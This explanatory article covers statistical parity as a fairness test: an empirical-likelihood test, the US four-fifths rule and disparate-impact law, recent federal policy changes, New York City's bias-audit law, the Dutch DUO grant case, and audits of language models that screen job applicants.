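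Suppose a lender accepts 38 of 100 people in a group, and the hypothesis is that the true acceptance rate is 50%. Without the hypothesis, each person has a weight of 0.01. To make the weighted acceptance rate 50%, each accepted person needs a weight of 0.5/38 = 0.0132 and each refused person a weight of 0.5/62 = 0.0081. The test statistic is −2 times the sum of log(100 × weight) over all 100 people, which is 5.8. This is above 3.84, the limit at the 5% level, so the test rejects the hypothesis.

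For comparing one group's acceptance rate with a fixed benchmark, this method is identical to the ordinary likelihood-ratio test for a proportion. It is more useful for skewed quantities, such as the size of a prediction error, because it does not assume a particular distribution.

Tang and colleagues compared empirical-likelihood confidence regions with bootstrap ones in simulations with 2 to 10 groups and 2,000 to 8,000 people. Both kinds were meant to contain the true values 95% of the time. The bootstrap regions did so 89% to 93% of the time, and the empirical-likelihood regions 94% to 95%. A faster approximation was nearly as good in large samples, but its regions contained the true values only 91% of the time with ten groups and 2,000 people. With ten groups and 4,000 people, the bootstrap simulations took 50 minutes and the approximation about two seconds. The simulations measured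 squared prediction errors rather than acceptance rates, so they do not show that the method improves an audit of statistical parity.

Their audit of COMPAS compares positive predictive values, so it doesn't concern statistical parity either, although the abstract refers to "positive prediction rate". With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the method flagged African-American men under 25 as having a higher positive predictive value than white defendants. It also flagged women under 25 and white people over 45 as having lower values than the overall average. A high value for young black men means that their high-risk ratings were right more often, not that more of them received such a rating.

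The evidence for these differences is also weaker than it appears. For all black defendants, Tang and colleagues report a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points for the difference from white defendants. That interval treats the white defendants' rate as exact, though it too is estimated from a sample. In ProPublica's published counts, 1,369 of 2,174 black defendants rated high-risk reoffended, as did 505 of 854 white defendants. The standard formula for two independent groups gives an interval from just below zero to 7.7 points, so the difference is not quite significant. The flag for young black men has the same problem because it relies on the same benchmark. The proof that the procedure limits false alarms also requires groups that do not overlap, but the audit uses overlapping groups, some defined by sex and age and others by race and age.

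## How do law and practice use statistical parity as a test?

Regulators and courts mostly treat unequal acceptance rates as a reason to ask for a justification, and seldom as proof that a decision rule is unlawful. The best-known numerical test is the four-fifths rule in US employment law. The lender's parity ratio of 0.76 would fall just short of its 0.8 threshold. Since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing the policy behind the four-fifths rule, although Congress has not changed the underlying statute.

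### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These apply to any procedure an employer uses to hire, promote or dismiss people, from written tests to interviews. As the EEOC (2024) words the rule, the agencies will generally regard an acceptance rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The calculation has four steps:

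1. Divide the number of people accepted from each group by the number who applied.
2. Find the group with the highest rate.
3. Divide each other group's rate by that one. The result is the parity ratio, which lawyers call the impact ratio.
4. Check whether any ratio is below 0.8.

The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* gives an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios of the last three rates to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact. Each group is compared with the group that has the highest hiring rate, so white or male applicants can also be the disadvantaged group.

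The agencies call this a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. The table shows how they would judge four other cases, with the loan example added as if its 2,000 applicants were seeking jobs.

| Accepted | Rates | Parity ratio | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 white, 12 of 40 black applicants | 60%, 30% | 0.50 | Usually |
| 3 of 20 men, 1 of 10 women | 15%, 10% | 0.67 | No, too few people |
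| 16 of 80 white, 3 of 20 black applicants | 20%, 15% | 0.75 | No, too few people |
| Non-Hispanic white and Hispanic people without an arrest record, nationwide | 96%, 90% | 0.94 | Yes |
| 500 of 1,000 in A, 380 of 1,000 in B | 50%, 38% | 0.76 | Usually |

In the third case, hiring one more black applicant in place of a white one would give black applicants the higher rate. The agencies generally consider it inappropriate to act on a difference that a single decision could reverse. They may look at a longer period, because a lower rate that persists for years would count as adverse impact. In the loan example, B would need 20 more acceptances to reach a ratio of 0.8.

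These exceptions matter because the rule often gives false alarms in small samples. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups and each applicant has a 20% chance of being hired. The ratio will fall below 0.8 about 43% of the time, even though the employer treats the groups alike. With 1,000 applicants per group, this happens about 1% of the time. The agencies chose not to rely on significance tests because such tests often miss large real differences when an employer hires few people.

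In the arrest-record case, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.94, which passes the four-fifths rule, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies count this as adverse impact because the difference is both statistically and practically significant. An employer that makes large numbers of decisions can therefore pass the rule and still be found to have an adverse impact.

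The rule can also miss discrimination because of what it compares. The agencies look first at the whole selection process, and usually examine a single test or interview only if the final result shows adverse impact. An employer could therefore pass by using a test that favours men and an interview that favours women, although the Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that an equal final result does not excuse a discriminatory test. The Guidelines also do not require comparisons between combinations of race and sex, such as black women and white men. The lender in the earlier example, which refuses every man of race B and every woman of race A, would have a ratio of 1 by sex and by race. However, the agencies add that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination.

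### From unequal rates to unlawful discrimination

Adverse impact is one part of the legal doctrine of disparate impact. The doctrine dates from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), a Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, forbids such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The constitutional standard is less strict. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Court held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection simply because it affects one race more than another.

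Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim that reaches trial now has three steps:

1. The person suing must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

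A low parity ratio helps only with the first step, and may not be enough to satisfy it. In Wards Cove v. Atonio (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite while most people in other jobs were white. The Court required them to identify the specific practices that had caused the disparity.

If the lender's rule were a hiring rule, the employer would have a good defence at the second step, because in both groups people with a clean record are far more likely to succeed than those without one. Under the Guidelines, an employer can "validate" a procedure with evidence like this that it predicts performance. The legal test therefore resembles conditional statistical parity in which only job-related characteristics may explain a difference. A rule with a ratio of 0.85 can be unlawful if it has nothing to do with the job, even though a rule with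 a ratio of 0.76 can be lawful.

### Why equalising the rates may be unlawful

Setting a separate cut-off for each group is the most accurate way for an employer whose ratio is too low to reach parity. But Title VII also forbids treating individuals differently because of their race or sex, and the 1991 ban on race-norming rules out separate cut-offs on employment tests. Title VII does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

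The Supreme Court considered the conflict between these duties in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than the others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that throwing them out was itself discrimination, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would lose such a claim. A low ratio alone does not provide that basis, since the employer might have been able to justify the test.

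It is safer for an employer to choose a different procedure for everyone before anyone applies. Under the Guidelines, employers should choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are about equally valid. A developer could do this by comparing several models that ignore group membership and adopting one that is among the most accurate and has a small parity gap.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, a developer who retrained a hiring model to bring racial groups' acceptance rates closer together could be breaking the law even if the model never used race. The argument goes further than *Ricci*, in which the city discarded the results of people who had already taken the test.

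### Federal policy since 2025

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use artificial intelligence, including by applying the four-fifths rule. The federal agency removed the document from its website in January 2025.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). That December, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Congress had never written disparate impact into Title VI, so the department could do this without a change in the statute.

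Title VII was harder to change because Congress had written the doctrine into it. In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards racial quotas. It did not reject disparate impact altogether, but reinterpreted it as a way of detecting likely *intentional* discrimination. It would make claims harder to win at each step:

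- The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and outside factors did not.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose.
- Any proposed alternative must work just as well, including on cost. If that is debatable, the employer wins.

The opinion's objection to the burden on employers has some merit. To document a study showing that a test predicts performance, an employer must supply 34 items that the Guidelines class as essential. The legal argument is weaker. The idea that disparate impact is only a tool for detecting intent comes from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in Ricci, and no other part of that decision adopted it. The Office also relies on Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 decision that read a similar requirement into a different statute, the Voting Rights Act. In Griggs, the company lost even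 though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Yet it would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests and high-school graduation are job-related, and these are very close to the two requirements the Court struck down in Griggs.

Several agencies have since acted on the opinion or on related orders:

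- The OPM, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed the Guidelines from its regulations. The change took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, which expects little practical effect on private employers.
- The Labor Department withdrew its rules for federal contractors from 26 October 2026, in the OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*. The parts it lists include the one in which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) repeated the four-fifths rule.
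- The EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, the subject of one of the agencies' own examples of adverse impact.

The EEOC's copy of the Guidelines was the main one left. The agency's regulatory agenda includes two items on rescinding it, which are on different tracks, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

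Losing demographic data may matter more than losing the threshold. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed removing its reporting requirements for employers. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* says these requirements cover workforce demographics. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they don't give acceptance rates, but investigators can use them to decide where to look. If employers also stopped recording applicants' race and sex, nobody could calculate a parity ratio without inferring those attributes.

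None of these steps repeals Title VII. The opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring point out, and people can still sue employers for disparate impact. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that claims under state law also survive. The opinion does not address age, which is at issue in the private case Mobley v. Workday. In May 2025, a federal judge in California preliminarily approved a collective action in that case by applicants over 40 who say that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them. Courts may accept the Justice Department's reading, but an employer that stopped checking its acceptance rates now would be taking a risk.

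### New York City's published ratios

New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including parity ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

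For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. These shares can be very different from the shares the employer accepts. In the earlier table of the lender's scores, the median is 2. 50% of A and 38% of B score higher, so the published ratio would be 0.76. An employer that interviewed only people with the top score of 4 would accept 20% of A and 5% of B, a ratio of 0.25. The rules also sometimes let employers share an audit, so a published ratio may be based on other companies' applicants.

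In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports for only 18. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under it, and those that use no such tool have nothing to publish. An employer with a low ratio also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, because publishing the figure could help someone sue.

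The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, let alone how it treated other people.

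### Indirect discrimination and Dutch student grants

European Union law has a similar doctrine, indirect discrimination, which applies when a neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. As in the United States, unequal rates call for a justification, and claimants don't have to prove intent. But EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so courts decide case by case how large the disadvantage must be.

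Dutch public bodies often look at representativity, which compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Exact representativity is the same as statistical parity, but the two measure violations differently. Suppose a group makes up 20% of students and 40% of those selected for a fraud check. The group is over-represented by a factor of 2, but its members are 2.7 times as likely as other students to be selected, because those other students are under-represented.

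In the best-known Dutch case of this kind, the education agency DUO used a risk profile for about a decade to help choose which students to investigate for false grant claims. DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. The profile was based on a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental home. It did not include ethnicity, but students with a migration background were over-represented among those DUO checked. For instance, vocational students received higher risk scores and were more likely to have a migration background. In March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and the government later set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

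Representativity was a practical test because DUO did not know which unchecked students were cheating. Comparing base rates first, as Bargh and colleagues recommend, would have required checking a random sample of students. Over-representation showed that DUO needed evidence for each criterion, though it did not by itself show that the profile was unjustified.

### Audits of language models that screen applicants

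Audits of hiring software measure two quantities: the parity ratio among real applicants and the effect of changing the name on an otherwise identical CV. News reports often call both "bias". The lender's rule, which considers only payment records, would pass every name-swapping test but has a parity ratio of 0.76. A model that favoured names from group B by just enough to offset B's weaker records would satisfy parity but fail the name-swapping test.

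*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg et al., 2025) reports parity ratios for about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, using the candidates' declared sex and race. For the best general-purpose language models, the lowest ratio was 0.809 or less between racial groups and 0.773 between combinations of race and sex. A model could therefore narrowly pass the four-fifths rule by race but fail it for a combination. An audit under New York's law would reveal that failure, but the Guidelines would not require anyone to check for it. The researchers' own specialised model had higher ratios, at 0.957 and 0.906. They work for Eightfold, which sells the model, so an independent test would be more convincing.

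Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured the second quantity in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* by changing names and other signs of race and sex while keeping the candidates' qualifications the same. In simple tests, instructions to avoid discrimination appeared to work. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favoured black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

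The two results are compatible because a model can favour the names of a group's members and still accept them at a lower rate, if their CVs contain fewer of the qualifications that raise its scores. In court, a difference caused by the name alone is evidence of unequal treatment, which an employer cannot defend as a business necessity, while a low ratio of acceptance rates among real applicants raises a question of disparate impact. An employer therefore needs both tests.
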